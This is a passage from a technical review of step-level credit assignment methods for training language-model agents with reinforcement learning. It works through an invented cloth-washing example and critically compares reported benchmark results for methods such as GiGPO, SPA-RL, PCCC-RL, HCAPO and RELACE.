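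The whole method takes about 1.5 times as long per round as GRPO. On ALFWorld, running the policy took 117 seconds a round and the replays took 61 seconds, on ordinary processors. Replays for different trajectories can run in parallel, but within one trajectory the algorithm needs the result of each test before it can set up the next. Wen and colleagues' claim that all the replays can run in parallel is therefore too broad.

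Replay also requires an environment that responds to the same actions in the same way each time. Simulated houses, simulated shops and many programming tasks do this. *TRIM* (2026) removes unneeded code from coding agents' work by minimising their trajectories, and runs the task's test suite to check each shorter candidate. A live search engine may return different pages a week later, although Wen and colleagues count web search as replayable.

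### Spotting redundant steps by reading

Where replay isn't possible, someone has to read the trajectory and decide. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Redundant or Necessary?*, built a benchmark called RedundancyBench to find out how well language models do this. They ran a model on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, and kept the 200 successful trajectories out of 278. These contain more than 8,000 steps. Because the tasks' fixed sets of tools limited the kinds of waste that arose naturally, Hu and colleagues also inserted some redundant steps artificially. They distinguish four types:

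| Type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | A tool call fails for an outside reason | A network error |
| Duplicated | A call repeats an earlier one and gets the same result | Fetching the same reservation twice |
| Incorrect | A call has nothing to do with the task or can't work | Checking mobile data usage when the customer wants to cancel a flight |
| Exploratory | A call is part of a search but doesn't directly serve the goal | Looking up flight FA-1002 as well as FA-1003 when the customer wants to cancel FA-1003 |

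Simple rules first flagged candidate steps, such as identical calls, error messages and calls missing from the task's reference solution. Six experts then corrected the flags and checked samples of one another's work. Each trajectory took about an hour because they often had to track dependencies across dozens of steps.

Hu and colleagues define a step as redundant if the task would still succeed with that step removed and everything else unchanged. But their labels come from the rules and the experts, and sometimes don't fit this definition. For example, looking up a customer's details changes nothing, so replaying the later calls without the lookup would normally succeed, yet the experts' guidelines list such a lookup as an example of a necessary step. Conversely, a step that makes one necessary call and one redundant call is labeled redundant as a whole, although removing it could break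 the solution. The experts also had instructions to label a step redundant when they were unsure.

Hu and colleagues then asked three language models to find the redundant steps, showing them different amounts of context. The measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged steps that really are redundant with the share of redundant steps the model flagged. A perfect score is 100%. The table gives the mean over the three kinds of business:

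| What the model saw | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The step alone | 11.5% | 8.2% | 7.4% |
| The step and three on each side | 20.5% | 24.9% | 24.3% |
| The whole trajectory | 13.4% | 22.9% | 28.8% |

Hu and colleagues report 24.88% as the best result, from DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a few neighbouring steps. Their printed averages for GPT-5.4 are lower than those in the table (4.25%, 15.08% and 16.69%) and don't match the scores printed for the separate businesses. The averages for the other two models do match. The discrepancy affects the study's conclusion that some context helps and too much hurts. This holds for GPT-4o and, by a small margin, for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but GPT-5.4's scores for the separate businesses rise with every increase in context.

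All these scores are low. Models did better when asked only whether a trajectory contained any redundant step, answering correctly up to about 71% of the time. They also did much better on telecoms tasks, where GPT-5.4 reached 57% with the whole trajectory, than on shop tasks, where no score exceeded 10%. Giving GPT-4o the reference solution for the airline tasks raised its score with the whole trajectory from 12.5% to 24.4%, so the labels are hard to reproduce even when the right actions are provided. The labels themselves may be part of the difficulty, because the guidelines often depart from the definition. The measure also gives no credit for correctly reporting that a trajectory has no redundant steps.

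The 95% agreement of TrajEvolve's small classifier isn't comparable with the lower F1 scores of these much larger models, because a classifier can agree with most labels by calling most steps necessary, which doesn't earn it a high F1. TrajEvolve's classifier also trained on thousands of labels from the same environment, all produced by one consistent procedure.

### Whether a failed search is redundant

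Both projects count unsuccessful searching as waste. Wen and colleagues label the four steps at the two wrong drawers redundant, and Hu and colleagues make exploration one of their four types of redundancy. *TRIAGE* instead treats opening a container as useful exploration. The four steps are redundant in the finished solution, since nobody who knew where the knife was would open those drawers, but whether the agent made a bad decision depends on what it could have known.

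Suppose the cloth is equally likely to be in either drawer, and nothing in the house hints at which. An agent that opens drawer A first finds the cloth in half of all houses, and the removal test labels that step necessary. In the other half, the agent makes the same decision with the same information, but the test labels the step redundant only because the agent was unlucky.

This kind of luck averages out. TrajEvolve gives a reward of 10 for a success and subtracts the share of redundant steps. Suppose half the attempts in a group open drawer A first and half open drawer B first, and all of them then take the cloth, wash it and put it on the shelf. If the cloth is in B, the attempts that began with A have one redundant step in five and score 10 − 0.2 = 9.8, while the others score 10. Dividing by the standard deviation turns this difference into advantages of −1 and +1. In a house with the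 cloth in A, the advantages swap. If the cloth is in each drawer equally often, the policy learns no preference over many houses, though the alternating advantages make learning noisier. If the cloth is usually in B, the policy correctly learns to look there first.

The algorithm can penalize a check before acting every time the agent makes it, so averaging over runs doesn't remove the penalty. In another invented version of the task, the cloth comes folded, and in one house in five it has a stain inside. An agent that unfolds the cloth washes it if it sees a stain, while an agent that shelves it without unfolding it fails whenever there is a stain. Unfolding changes the cloth, so the algorithm tests that step, and it always finds the step redundant. Even when the cloth is stained, the replay succeeds without the unfolding because it still includes the washing that the agent chose after seeing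 the stain.

If half the attempts in each group unfold the cloth, and none of them opens a wrong drawer, the rewards are as follows:

| House | Reward with unfolding | Reward without | Advantage of the attempts that unfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cloth (four in five) | 10 − ¼ = 9.75 | 10 | −1 |
| Stained cloth (one in five) | 10 − ⅕ = 9.80 | 0 | +1 |

Attempts that unfold earn 9.76 on average, and attempts that don't earn 8. But dividing by each group's standard deviation makes a loss of 0.25 count as much as a gain of 9.8. Attempts that unfold therefore have an average advantage of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (+1) = −0.6, so training discourages a check that raises the success rate from 80% to 100%.

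Real groups also contain attempts that fail for other reasons, which increases the standard deviation and shrinks the penalty. The effect should be weakest on hard tasks and strongest late in training, when nearly every attempt succeeds. TrajEvolve exempts actions that only observe. This protects many checks, but not those that require the agent to open, unfold or move something to see it.

The step bonus stops at the first step the classifier labels redundant, so an agent that opens one empty drawer at the start can lose the bonus for everything it does well afterward. Deleting failed searches also produces examples in which the agent walks straight to the knife as if it had known where it was. Training on these examples helps if knives are usually on countertops, but if they could be anywhere, it trains the policy to guess.

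Penalizing every tool call, rather than only redundant ones, can make a search agent less accurate. Mo and colleagues trained agents on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Rewarding only correct answers gave 36.2% accuracy with about 31 turns per question. Adding a penalty for every tool call cut this to 21 turns, but accuracy fell to 29.4%. Their method, which gives correct answers a larger reward when a larger share of the steps carried evidence, reached 35.7% with about 26 turns.

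That method also counts fruitless searches as redundant, yet accuracy barely fell, so a mild penalty on failed searches is evidently not always harmful. However, the agents were wrong on most questions, so their groups probably contained many failures, which would dilute the penalty. The result doesn't show what would happen to an agent that already succeeds 90% of the time.

Another option is to penalise only repetition. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) subtract one fortieth of the success reward whenever a step returns an observation the agent has already seen in that attempt. The agent isn't penalised for opening an empty drawer the first time, but it is penalised when a command fails again in the same way or when it looks again at an unchanged shelf.

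To isolate the penalty's effect, Dupty and colleagues trained two otherwise identical agents on ALFWorld for 100 rounds, one with the penalty and one without. In houses new to both agents, 37% of the penalised agent's steps led to a repeated observation, compared with 62% of the other agent's. The penalised agent also visited 6.9 different places per attempt instead of 4.9, and found the object it needed in 86% of attempts instead of 65%. After longer training, the method completed 94.0% of ALFWorld tasks. TrajEvolve reached 92.2% with the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, but the two results are not directly comparable because the number of training rounds and the step limit differed.

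The rule needs no replay and works on failed attempts as well as successful ones. However, it depends on observations repeating word for word, and it finds fewer kinds of waste than the removal test. In the cloth trajectory, the agent never saw the same observation twice, so the rule would penalise nothing and looking at the shelf would again go uncorrected.

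## Estimating how a step changes the chance of success

Letting the agent finish the task with newly chosen actions can test steps that only gather information, whereas replaying recorded actions can't. If the agent learned something useful from a step, it will choose better actions from there and succeed more often. Each new attempt to finish is a continuation, and the share of continuations that succeed estimates the chance of success.

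### Running continuations from a restored state

The direct method estimates the contrast from Zhang's survey by restoring the state before a step and running the policy from there. The policy attempts the rest of the task n times after the recorded action and n times after an alternative. The step's score is the success rate after the recorded action minus the success rate after the alternative.

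*Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* (2024), an early version for agents, scored an action by the average outcome of continuations from it, without subtracting the outcome of an alternative. *CIPO* (2026), which trains agents to choose between single tools and "skills" that bundle several tools, adds the alternative. It finds the first action in an attempt that has a counterpart of the other type, swaps only that action, and lets the same policy complete the rest.

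A trainer can instead estimate the chance of success before and after each step and subtract. No alternative action is needed, and the scores have the fixed total that He and colleagues proved, the outcome minus the starting chance. To see why, write V₀ for the chance at the start, V₁ for the chance after step 1, and so on, with the outcome R standing in for the chance after the last of T steps. The scores are then:

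(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (R − V_T₋₁) = R − V₀

When the before-and-after scores are summed, every chance of success between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so the total is the last chance minus the first. The total of the scores against hand-picked alternatives isn't limited to this difference. In the cloth trajectory, those scores add up to 1.40, compared with 0.60 for the before-and-after scores.

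The fixed total stops an agent from collecting extra reward by adding steps. If a trainer rewarded the chance of success after every step, instead of the change in that chance, the six-step cloth trajectory would earn 0.45 + 0.70 + 0.80 + 0.80 + 0.95 + 1.00 = 4.70, including 0.80 for looking at the shelf. The shorter success, which goes straight to drawer B and never looks at the shelf, would earn only 3.45.

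*ViStep-RL* (2026) tested this difference on agents that work from images. It measures progress by the parts of a task the agent has verifiably completed rather than by continuations, but the arithmetic is the same. Rewarding the change in progress gave 25.8% strict task completion, rewarding the level gave 22.6%, and using no progress reward gave 23.8%. Rewarding the level was therefore, if anything, worse than not rewarding progress.

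*TACO* (2026) scores a tool call by comparing the answer the model would give just before the call with the answer it gives afterwards, which takes very little compute. The call scores above zero only if it turns a wrong answer into a right one, and below zero if it does the reverse. This works when a single call can settle the question. If the agent needs two facts, the search that finds the first leaves the answer wrong and scores 0, whereas continuations from that point would show that the chance of success had risen.

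### How many continuations it takes

Each continuation gives only a success or a failure, so the estimates are noisy. When the chance of success is near one half, a success rate from n continuations has a variance of 0.25/n. The difference between two such rates has twice that variance, so its standard error is √(0.5/n). With 16 continuations for each rate, the standard error is 0.18. Reducing it to 0.05 takes 200 continuations for each rate.

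A standard error of 0.18 is larger than most of the effects in the cloth trajectory. The error shrinks when success is nearly certain, but not by enough to rank the steps reliably. With 16 continuations at each point, looking at the shelf (true change 0) would score higher than washing the cloth (true change 0.15) roughly one time in four. Opening drawer A changes the chance of success by 0.05, and that change would be two standard errors from zero only with nearly 800 continuations each from the points before and after the step.

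These numbers are for one step, so they must be multiplied by the number of steps. At 200 per side, scoring the six-step trajectory against alternatives takes 6 × 400 = 2,400 continuations. The four attempts in the cloth group have 18 steps in total, so scoring them takes 7,200 continuations for one small task. Before-and-after scores need about half as many, since the chance after one step is also the chance before the next. But sharing estimates this way means that if the continuations after step 2 happen to go too well, step 2 scores too high and step 3 scores too low by the same amount.

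Using the same random draws on both sides of the comparison can also help, because luck that affects both results cancels in the subtraction. If the paired results have a correlation of one half, 100 pairs give as precise an estimate as 200 independent pairs. Even 100 is far too many for routine training. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, say that fresh rollouts from every state require a prohibitive amount of computation. Methods that need less computation give each step a noisy or indirect score and rely on training to average out the errors over many attempts.

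### Comparing attempts that pass through the same state

Feng and colleagues' method, GiGPO, gets its comparisons from attempts that the trainer has already paid for. The attempts in a group all begin from the same starting point, and many of them pass through the same states. GiGPO collects all the actions taken from one state and compares what followed:

step score = (discounted return after the action − mean return for that state) ÷ normaliser

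The discounted return is the final reward, reduced slightly for each step between the action and the end of the attempt. The normaliser is either the standard deviation of the returns for that state or 1. GiGPO then adds the step score to the attempt's ordinary GRPO advantage.

The table shows this applied to the four cloth attempts, with no discount and a normaliser of 1. A "state" here consists of where the cloth is, whether it is clean and which drawers are open.

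| State | Action | Result of the attempt | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Open drawer A | Success | +0.50 |
| Start | Open drawer B | One success, two failures | +0.50, −0.50, −0.50 |
| Cloth in view, drawer A closed | Take the cloth | One success, two failures | +0.67, −0.33, −0.33 |
| Holding dirty cloth, drawer A closed | Wash it | One success, one failure | +0.75, −0.25 |
| Holding dirty cloth, drawer A closed | Put it on the shelf | Failure | −0.25 |
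| Holding dirty cloth, drawer A closed | Look at the shelf | Failure | −0.25 |
| Holding dirty cloth, drawer A open | Look at the shelf | Success | 0 |
| Holding dirty cloth, drawer A open | Wash it | Success | 0 |
| Holding clean cloth, drawer A closed | Put it on the shelf | Success | +0.50 |
| Holding clean cloth, drawer A closed | Put it back in the drawer | Failure | −0.50 |

The three remaining steps started from states that nothing else shared, so they score 0 and keep only their GRPO advantage.

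Some of these scores clearly improve on GRPO's. Washing the cloth scores higher than shelving it dirty, and putting the clean cloth on the shelf scores higher than returning it to the drawer. But opening drawer A gets +0.50 while opening drawer B averages −0.17, because the one attempt that opened drawer A happened to succeed. GiGPO is in effect the direct method with a single continuation per action, and with so few continuations an action can get credit by luck, as washing a pot did in the *AdaStep* example. The comparison is also slightly less controlled than one made from a restored state, because two agents can find the house in the same state but have different histories.

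The discount separates the two zeros in the table. With a discount of 5% a step, looking at the shelf has a return of 0.90 and the washing that followed has a return of 0.95, so the look scores slightly below average. Dividing by the standard deviation turns these small differences from the average into −1 and +1. Feng and colleagues describe the same effect in WebShop, where an agent opens the wrong item, goes back to the results page and then opens the right one. Opening the wrong item scores lower than opening the right one because it came earlier, but higher than an action that led to failure in another attempt.

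Feng and colleagues' results, averaged over three training runs, were:

| Benchmark and model size | PPO (with a critic) | GRPO | GiGPO, dividing by the standard deviation | GiGPO, normaliser of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5 billion parameters | 54.4% | 72.8% | 86.7% | 86.1% |
| ALFWorld, 7 billion | 80.4% | 77.6% | 90.8% | 90.2% |
| WebShop, 1.5 billion | 51.5% | 56.8% | 65.0% | 67.4% |
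| WebShop, 7 billion | 68.7% | 66.1% | 72.8% | 75.2% |

PPO, an older algorithm, relies on a critic, and its results fit the complaint that critics are hard to train, at least for the small model. Removing either the step scores or the attempt-level advantages from GiGPO clearly hurt performance. The extra computation took about half a second of a 363-second training round.

These estimates depend on states recurring. In ALFWorld, over 65% of states appeared at least twice in a group of eight attempts. Early in training, many states recurred ten times or more, largely because the agent kept looping back to them. Late in training, most appeared six to eight times, or about once per attempt. Feng and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign of a consistent policy, but it also leaves fewer different actions to compare.

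Exact state matches may be scarce outside simulated houses, since a web page can differ by one advertisement. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* lists rare state overlap as one way existing step-credit methods fail. When no state recurs, GiGPO falls back to plain GRPO. Feng and colleagues suggest matching states that are similar but not identical.

### Learning to predict the chance of success

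A trained model can estimate the chance of success in states that it has never seen before. Xi and colleagues train AgentPRM to predict an action's promise, Q, and get its progress by subtraction:

progress of step t = Q of step t − Q of step t − 1

Xi and colleagues assume that the environment always responds to an action in the same way, so nothing uncertain happens between one action and the next choice. The previous action's promise can therefore serve as the "before" value. The training loss has separate terms that penalise errors in promise and errors in progress.

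The labels come from complete attempts, with no restarts. The last step's target is the actual outcome. Each earlier target blends that outcome with the model's own predictions for later steps, which is called temporal-difference learning. With the blending weight that Xi and colleagues chose, and no other discounting, the target for the first of six steps would be about 77% outcome and 23% prediction. A single outcome is still noisy, but the model fits thousands of them at once, so its estimate for one step also draws on similar steps in other attempts.

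Xi and colleagues tested the scores mostly by using them to guide an agent while it worked. In a beam search, the agent keeps several partial attempts, tries several next actions from each, and continues with those that score highest. Keeping eight attempts and trying eight actions from each, a 3-billion-parameter model completed 76.0% of WebShop tasks with AgentPRM, compared with 54.5% with a model that predicted only the value of each step and 57.0% with one trained only to judge outcomes. On BabyAI, a grid-world game, the results were closer, at 89.8%, 89.1% and 83.7% respectively. They also used the scores as rewards in training on two games and report steadier improvement than with the other reward models.

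They also compared their labels with labels from 16 continuations per step. The continuations used 1.9 times as many tokens on WebShop and 2.8 times as many on BabyAI, and gave somewhat worse results (70.5% on WebShop in the same search). This is weaker evidence against continuations than it looks, because the comparison labelled an action 1 if any of its 16 continuations succeeded. An action with a 20% chance of success has a 97% chance of getting that label, and every step in the cloth trajectory would almost certainly get it. Averaging the same 16 results would have used no more tokens and kept far more information.

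### Splitting the outcome into step scores

Wang, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *SPA-RL*, do without estimates of the chance of success. They train a model to give each step a score, with one requirement, that the scores in an attempt add up to its outcome:

loss = (sum of the step scores − outcome)²

The training data are ten attempts at each task by an agent that has so far only imitated expert examples. Nobody labels individual steps. Wang and colleagues expect the model to divide the reward among the steps in proportion to what each contributed.

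The loss doesn't guarantee that. Suppose every action had one fixed score. The two successful cloth attempts both earn 1 and differ only in that one also opens drawer A and looks at the shelf. The scores for those two extra actions must therefore add up to 0, but they could be +0.3 and −0.3 as easily as 0 and 0. Opening drawer B and taking the cloth occur together in every attempt, so the loss depends only on the sum of their scores. The real model is even less constrained, because its score for an action can also depend on the history before it. It could fit the outcomes perfectly by giving every step 0 except the last. The difficulty of fitting thousands of varied attempts presumably pushes it towards more sensible scores, as does what the underlying language model has already learned about household tasks.

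Wang and colleagues prove that their scores don't change the expected direction of training if the sums match the outcomes. In ordinary policy-gradient training, an action's credit is all the reward that comes from that point on, and moving reward between steps changes this credit only by an amount fixed before the action. The proof holds for any split with the right total, including a useless one, so it doesn't show that their scores help. A good split makes learning faster and less noisy.

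The proof also leaves out a second reward that the method uses, a bonus of 0.5 for every action the environment can execute. Even looking at the shelf, which does not help complete the task, would add 0.5. Before discounting, these bonuses would total 3.0 for the six-step cloth trajectory and 2.0 for the four-step one, compared with a reward of only 1 for completing the task.

A 3-billion-parameter model completed 106 of 134 unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks (79.1%), compared with 99 (73.9%) for PPO with the outcome reward alone. With only the step scores, or only the bonus for executable actions, it completed 104. So the step scores seem to help, but no more than a simple check that the command worked. In a separate comparison on ALFWorld, rewards from continuations did worse than the trained scores, while random rewards and equal shares of the outcome did no better than PPO.

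### Replaying only some of the steps

Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, return to the direct method but reduce the computation by applying it only to a sample of steps. Their agents search, read passages and check claims to answer questions that require several linked facts, such as where a museum's founder was born. At each selected decision, their method, PCCC-RL, restores the tools to their state before the decision and runs both the agent's action and an alternative. A frozen copy of the current policy then completes the task from each. The difference in final score, D, is 1, 0 or −1.

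A small model, trained on earlier replays, predicts a contribution d for every step. The method replays each step with a known probability q, and corrects the prediction when it does:

score = d, if the step was not replayed
score = d + (D − d) ÷ q, if it was

Suppose a step's true contribution is 0.15, the prediction is 0.10 and q is one quarter. Three times in four, the score stays at 0.10. Otherwise, the method adds four times the observed error, an average of 4 × 0.05 = 0.20. The overall average is 0.10 + ¼ × 0.20 = 0.15, which is correct even though the prediction was wrong. Individual scores are noisy, however. If the action succeeds in the replay and the alternative fails, this step's score jumps to 0.10 + 0.90 × 4 = 3.7. Better predictions remove only part of that noise, because the outcomes themselves are random.

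The alternative must depend only on the situation, not on the action the agent chose. Meng and colleagues show why with an example where one action always succeeds and the other always fails. If both are compared with the same reference, whatever it is, the successful action scores higher and the policy learns to take it. If each action is compared with itself, both score 0 and the policy learns nothing. *CIPO* uses an alternative that depends on the chosen action, since it replaces a skill with that skill's first tool. The resulting score fairly measures the effect of that swap, but by this argument it couldn't simply replace the advantage in training.

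Meng and colleagues gave every method the same number of generated tokens, replays included, and counted a question as solved only if the agent had both the right answer and the complete evidence:

| Training method | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.3% | 29.5% |
| Constrained training without replay | 51.8% | 31.0% |
| Same amount of replay, without the correction | 52.5% | 33.0% |
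| PCCC-RL | 56.7% | 36.8% |

The gain over uncorrected replay took many updates to appear. After a single update from identical data, it was 0.12 points on HotpotQA and 0.36 on MuSiQue, too small to distinguish from zero. For the same amount of ordinary experience, the method used about twice as much computation as training on outcomes alone. At the largest computing budget on MuSiQue, replaying steps uniformly did better than choosing them by the method's own rule. The method is also sensitive to verifier errors. When Meng and colleagues corrupted 20% of the verifier's labels, the MuSiQue result fell to 30.2%.

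### Credit for a first attempt and its correction

Before-and-after scores need care when they compare the current quality of the work instead of the chance of eventual success. Tian, Tang and Wu (2026), in *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit*, study this in a task with two actions. A model sees a picture of a figure and writes a program to draw it. It then sees what the program drew, or that the program failed to run, and writes a corrected version. Each version gets a score for how closely its drawing matches the original picture, or 0 if it doesn't run. The first version's score is S₀ and the corrected version's is S₁.

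The correction earns S₁ − S₀, and the first action earns the full S₁. Two invented attempts show why the first action shouldn't earn the improvement too:

| Attempt | First score (S₀) | Final score (S₁) | Improvement (S₁ − S₀) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor start | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Good start | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Both attempts end with a score of 0.8. If the first action were credited with the improvement in score, the poor start would get six times the credit of the good one, and the policy would learn to write bad first drafts to leave more room for improvement. If the first action is credited with the full final score, both starts get equal credit. Crediting the correction with the improvement doesn't create the same incentive, because the first score is already fixed when the model writes the correction.

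The credits follow from ordinary reinforcement learning. The first action brings an immediate gain of S₀ and the correction brings S₁ − S₀. Each action's credit is its own gain plus all later gains, so the first action gets S₀ + (S₁ − S₀) = S₁. Changes in the chance of success don't need this sum, because the chance of success already reflects what the policy will probably do later. For example, a bad draft that the policy can easily repair has a low S₀ but a high chance of success.

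Crediting the first action with S₀ alone is safer than crediting it with the improvement, but it ignores how easy a draft is to correct. When Tian and colleagues used S₀ alone, first drafts were slightly better at an early checkpoint, but corrections achieved almost nothing. Crediting the correction with the full S₁ caused more trouble. Under that rule, a correction that leaves a good draft unchanged earns more than one that rescues a bad draft. On 8,000 recorded attempts, switching to the full S₁ reversed the sign of the correction's advantage in 37.2% of cases. Both training runs that used it broke down after about 25 steps, when programs grew so long that most no longer ran. Tian and colleagues caution that this may be specific to their set-up.

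With the recommended credits, 92.7% of the model's first drafts ran successfully on 945 new images. The same starting model reached 88.25% after an equal number of further rounds of plain GRPO. Practice at correcting evidently improved the first drafts too, although the model also wrote two programs per attempt during that training.

### Dependence on the policy that finishes

A step can raise the chance of success only if the policy that takes the remaining steps can make use of it. Take two policies that each find the cloth half the time. Once the first finds the cloth, it always washes it and puts it on the shelf, so opening drawer B raises the chance of success from 0.50 to 1, a contribution of 0.50. The second does this only one time in 20, so the same step raises the chance from 0.025 to 0.05, a contribution of 0.025. With the second policy, the step looks nearly worthless, and its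 contribution is hard to detect because there is a 44% chance that 16 continuations from that point would all fail.

The low score is partly right for training, because finding the cloth does little to raise the chance of success if the policy doesn't then wash it. The step will gain value as the policy learns to wash. But with this scoring, early steps get little credit at the start of training, when the policy most needs guidance, and a low score is poor evidence that the step was a mistake.

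It also means that scores go out of date as the policy changes. Meng and colleagues show that if two policies differ in at most a share ε of their choices in any situation, and L decisions remain, a step's contribution can differ between them by at most 2Lε. With ten decisions left and a 2% difference, that allows a shift of 0.4, which is more than most steps in the cloth trajectory contribute. The bound is a worst case, but it explains why PCCC-RL takes a new frozen copy of the policy for every batch.

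*Watch Every Step!* instead uses one fixed policy, an agent trained on demonstrations, to finish every attempt. A competent finisher can succeed after a good step where the learner would fail, so the step still gets credit, and using the same finisher throughout keeps the scoring consistent during training. However, a step may also get credit when only the finisher can make use of it, and Meng and colleagues' proof that their scores move training in the right direction holds only when the finisher is the current policy. *SPA-RL* also depends on a policy other than the current one, though less obviously. Its model scores steps without any policy finishing the attempt, but it learned from attempts the agent made before reinforcement learning began, so its scores reflect what that weaker agent tended to do next.

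## Inferring contribution from action and answer probabilities

Continuations show what an action leads to, but they have to be run. Hindsight credit assignment instead uses attempts that have already finished. If an action appears more often in successful attempts than in attempts generally, it probably helped. Language models allow this comparison with little compute, because they can assign a probability to a recorded action without repeating it. A related method for search agents measures how much each search raised the model's probability of the correct answer.

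### Working back from the outcome

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, compared two probabilities for the same action in the same situation. One is π, how often the policy takes the action. The other is h, how often the policy took it in the attempts that went on to succeed. There are two ways to write the probability that an attempt contains the action and also succeeds, and they must agree:

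π × P(success given the action) = P(success) × h

Dividing both sides by π × P(success) gives Bayes' rule in the form that the method uses:

h ÷ π = P(success given the action) ÷ P(success)

The ratio is above 1 if the action made success more likely, below 1 if it made success less likely, and 1 if it made no difference.

Suppose the policy takes an action in 20% of attempts, 30% of attempts succeed, and half of the successes contain the action. Out of 100 attempts, 20 contain the action, and 15 of those succeed, so the success rate with the action is 15 ÷ 20 = 75%. The formula gives the same answer, 0.30 × 0.50 ÷ 0.20 = 0.75. The action's advantage over the policy's usual behaviour is 0.75 − 0.30 = 0.45.

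Harutyunyan and colleagues also derive a credit for each single attempt that contains the action:

credit = (1 − π ÷ h) × reward

Here the action scores 1 − 0.20 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6 when the attempt succeeds and 0 when it fails. Three in four attempts with the action succeed, so its average score is 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45, as before. An action that makes no difference has h = π, so it scores 0 in every attempt, even when the attempt succeeds by luck. GiGPO, by contrast, gave a score of +0.50 to opening drawer A for one lucky success.

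But anyone who has those 100 attempts can count 15 successes out of 20 directly, so calculating h from the same counts adds nothing. Using h helps only if a model can estimate it in situations with few attempts to count. Harutyunyan and colleagues trained a model to predict the action from the situation and the outcome, and tested it on small artificial problems. In one, every position in a chain offered a shortcut to the goal, which the policy might rarely take. Their method learned to use the shortcut faster than a standard algorithm with a critic, because it could also learn about the shortcut from attempts that took the longer route.

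*GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) shows that when an action always has the same effect and the chance of success depends only on the current state, the ratio equals the chance of success after the step divided by the chance before it. Hindsight credit is then the before-and-after score with division instead of subtraction. In the cloth trajectory, the ratios for steps 1 to 6 are 1.13, 1.56, 1.14, 1.00, 1.19 and 1.05.

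Division does help when a policy seldom finishes the task. For the two policies at the end of the previous section, subtraction scored finding the cloth at 0.50 and 0.025. Division scores it at 2 for both, because the step doubled each policy's chance of success. An early step can thus keep its credit while the policy is still bad at later steps, although a ratio of two tiny probabilities is hard to estimate.

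### Putting the outcome in the prompt

A language agent writes its actions as text, so there is no short list of actions for a predictor to choose from. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, get round this with a method called HCAPO. After a successful attempt, they add the final state to the prompt for each step and calculate how likely the policy would have been to write the action it took:

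score = (geometric mean of the action's token probabilities)^(1/5)
weight = score ÷ mean score over the attempt's steps, kept between 0.8 and 1.2

The geometric mean stops long actions from scoring low just because they have more tokens, and the fifth root evens out the scores. HCAPO multiplies the weight by the attempt's reward, discounted by 5% for each remaining step. It then normalises the result across the group and adds it to the GRPO advantage.

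The theory divides by π, the action's probability without knowledge of the outcome, but HCAPO never computes it. Tan and colleagues substitute the attempt's mean score, arguing that π is the average of h over all possible outcomes. That holds for one action in one situation, averaged over successes and failures, whereas HCAPO averages over different actions in different situations, all with the same outcome. An action that the policy nearly always takes therefore gets a high weight whether or not it contributed anything.

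Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026), in *RELACE*, score each action twice, once with the original prompt and once with the outcome in it:

ratio = score with the outcome ÷ score without it
weight = ratio ÷ mean ratio over the attempt's steps, kept between 0.8 and 1.2

Their scores are calculated like geometric means, but without taking the fifth root. The table compares the two methods on an invented three-step attempt. The decisive action has the probabilities from the worked example.

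| Action | Probability without the outcome | Probability with it | Ratio in theory | HCAPO weight | RELACE weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.18 | 0.80 |
| Decisive | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 1.05 | 1.20 |
| Wasteful | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

HCAPO gives the routine action the most credit. RELACE correctly ranks the decisive action first, but it gives the routine action no more credit than the wasteful one. Dividing by the mean ratio (1.25 here) moves the neutral point away from 1, and the limits then remove the remaining difference.

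The geometric mean also shrinks real effects. If an action has ten tokens and the outcome makes the whole action 2.5 times as likely, the ratio of the two geometric means is only the tenth root of 2.5, or about 1.10.

RELACE also multiplies its weights by the discounted reward, but then compares actions taken from the same state, as GiGPO does. Both methods discard any negative correction to a step in a successful attempt, so looking at the shelf would keep at least its full GRPO advantage. In a failed attempt the reward is 0, so the product is 0 whatever the weight, and the hindsight weights can't distinguish the sound steps, such as washing the cloth before putting it back in the drawer.

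The table gives success rates for the two methods and for GraphHCA, which estimates the ratio without prompting. Each cell begins with the GRPO result from the same study.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5 billion parameters | ALFWorld, 7 billion | WebShop, 1.5 billion | WebShop, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | 72.8% → 87.0% | 77.6% → 91.4% | 56.8% → 68.5% | 66.1% → 73.8% |
| RELACE | 77.9% → 96.4% | 83.3% → 97.7% | 71.4% → 79.4% | 75.0% → 82.3% |
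| GraphHCA | 71.1% → 95.7% | 73.4% → 96.9% | 64.1% → 81.3% | 75.4% → 82.4% |

HCAPO scores close to GiGPO, which reached 86.7% and 90.8% on ALFWorld. On WebShop with the smaller model, Chakrabarti and Indurthi report that RELACE beats HCAPO by 10.9 points. But they took HCAPO's score from the HCAPO paper and GRPO's from another study, and in their table even plain GRPO beats HCAPO. It is safer to compare each method's gain over the GRPO score in the same row, and by that measure HCAPO gains more than RELACE on WebShop with the smaller model.

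RELACE beat GiGPO by 5.5 points on ALFWorld and 5.6 on WebShop with the smaller model, but this lead may not come entirely from hindsight either. RELACE discounts the reward by 40% for each remaining step, whereas the GiGPO baseline discounted it by 5%. RELACE's discount can outweigh any effect of the hindsight score, because one extra step before the end divides the reward by 1.67, while RELACE's largest weight is only 1.5 times its smallest.

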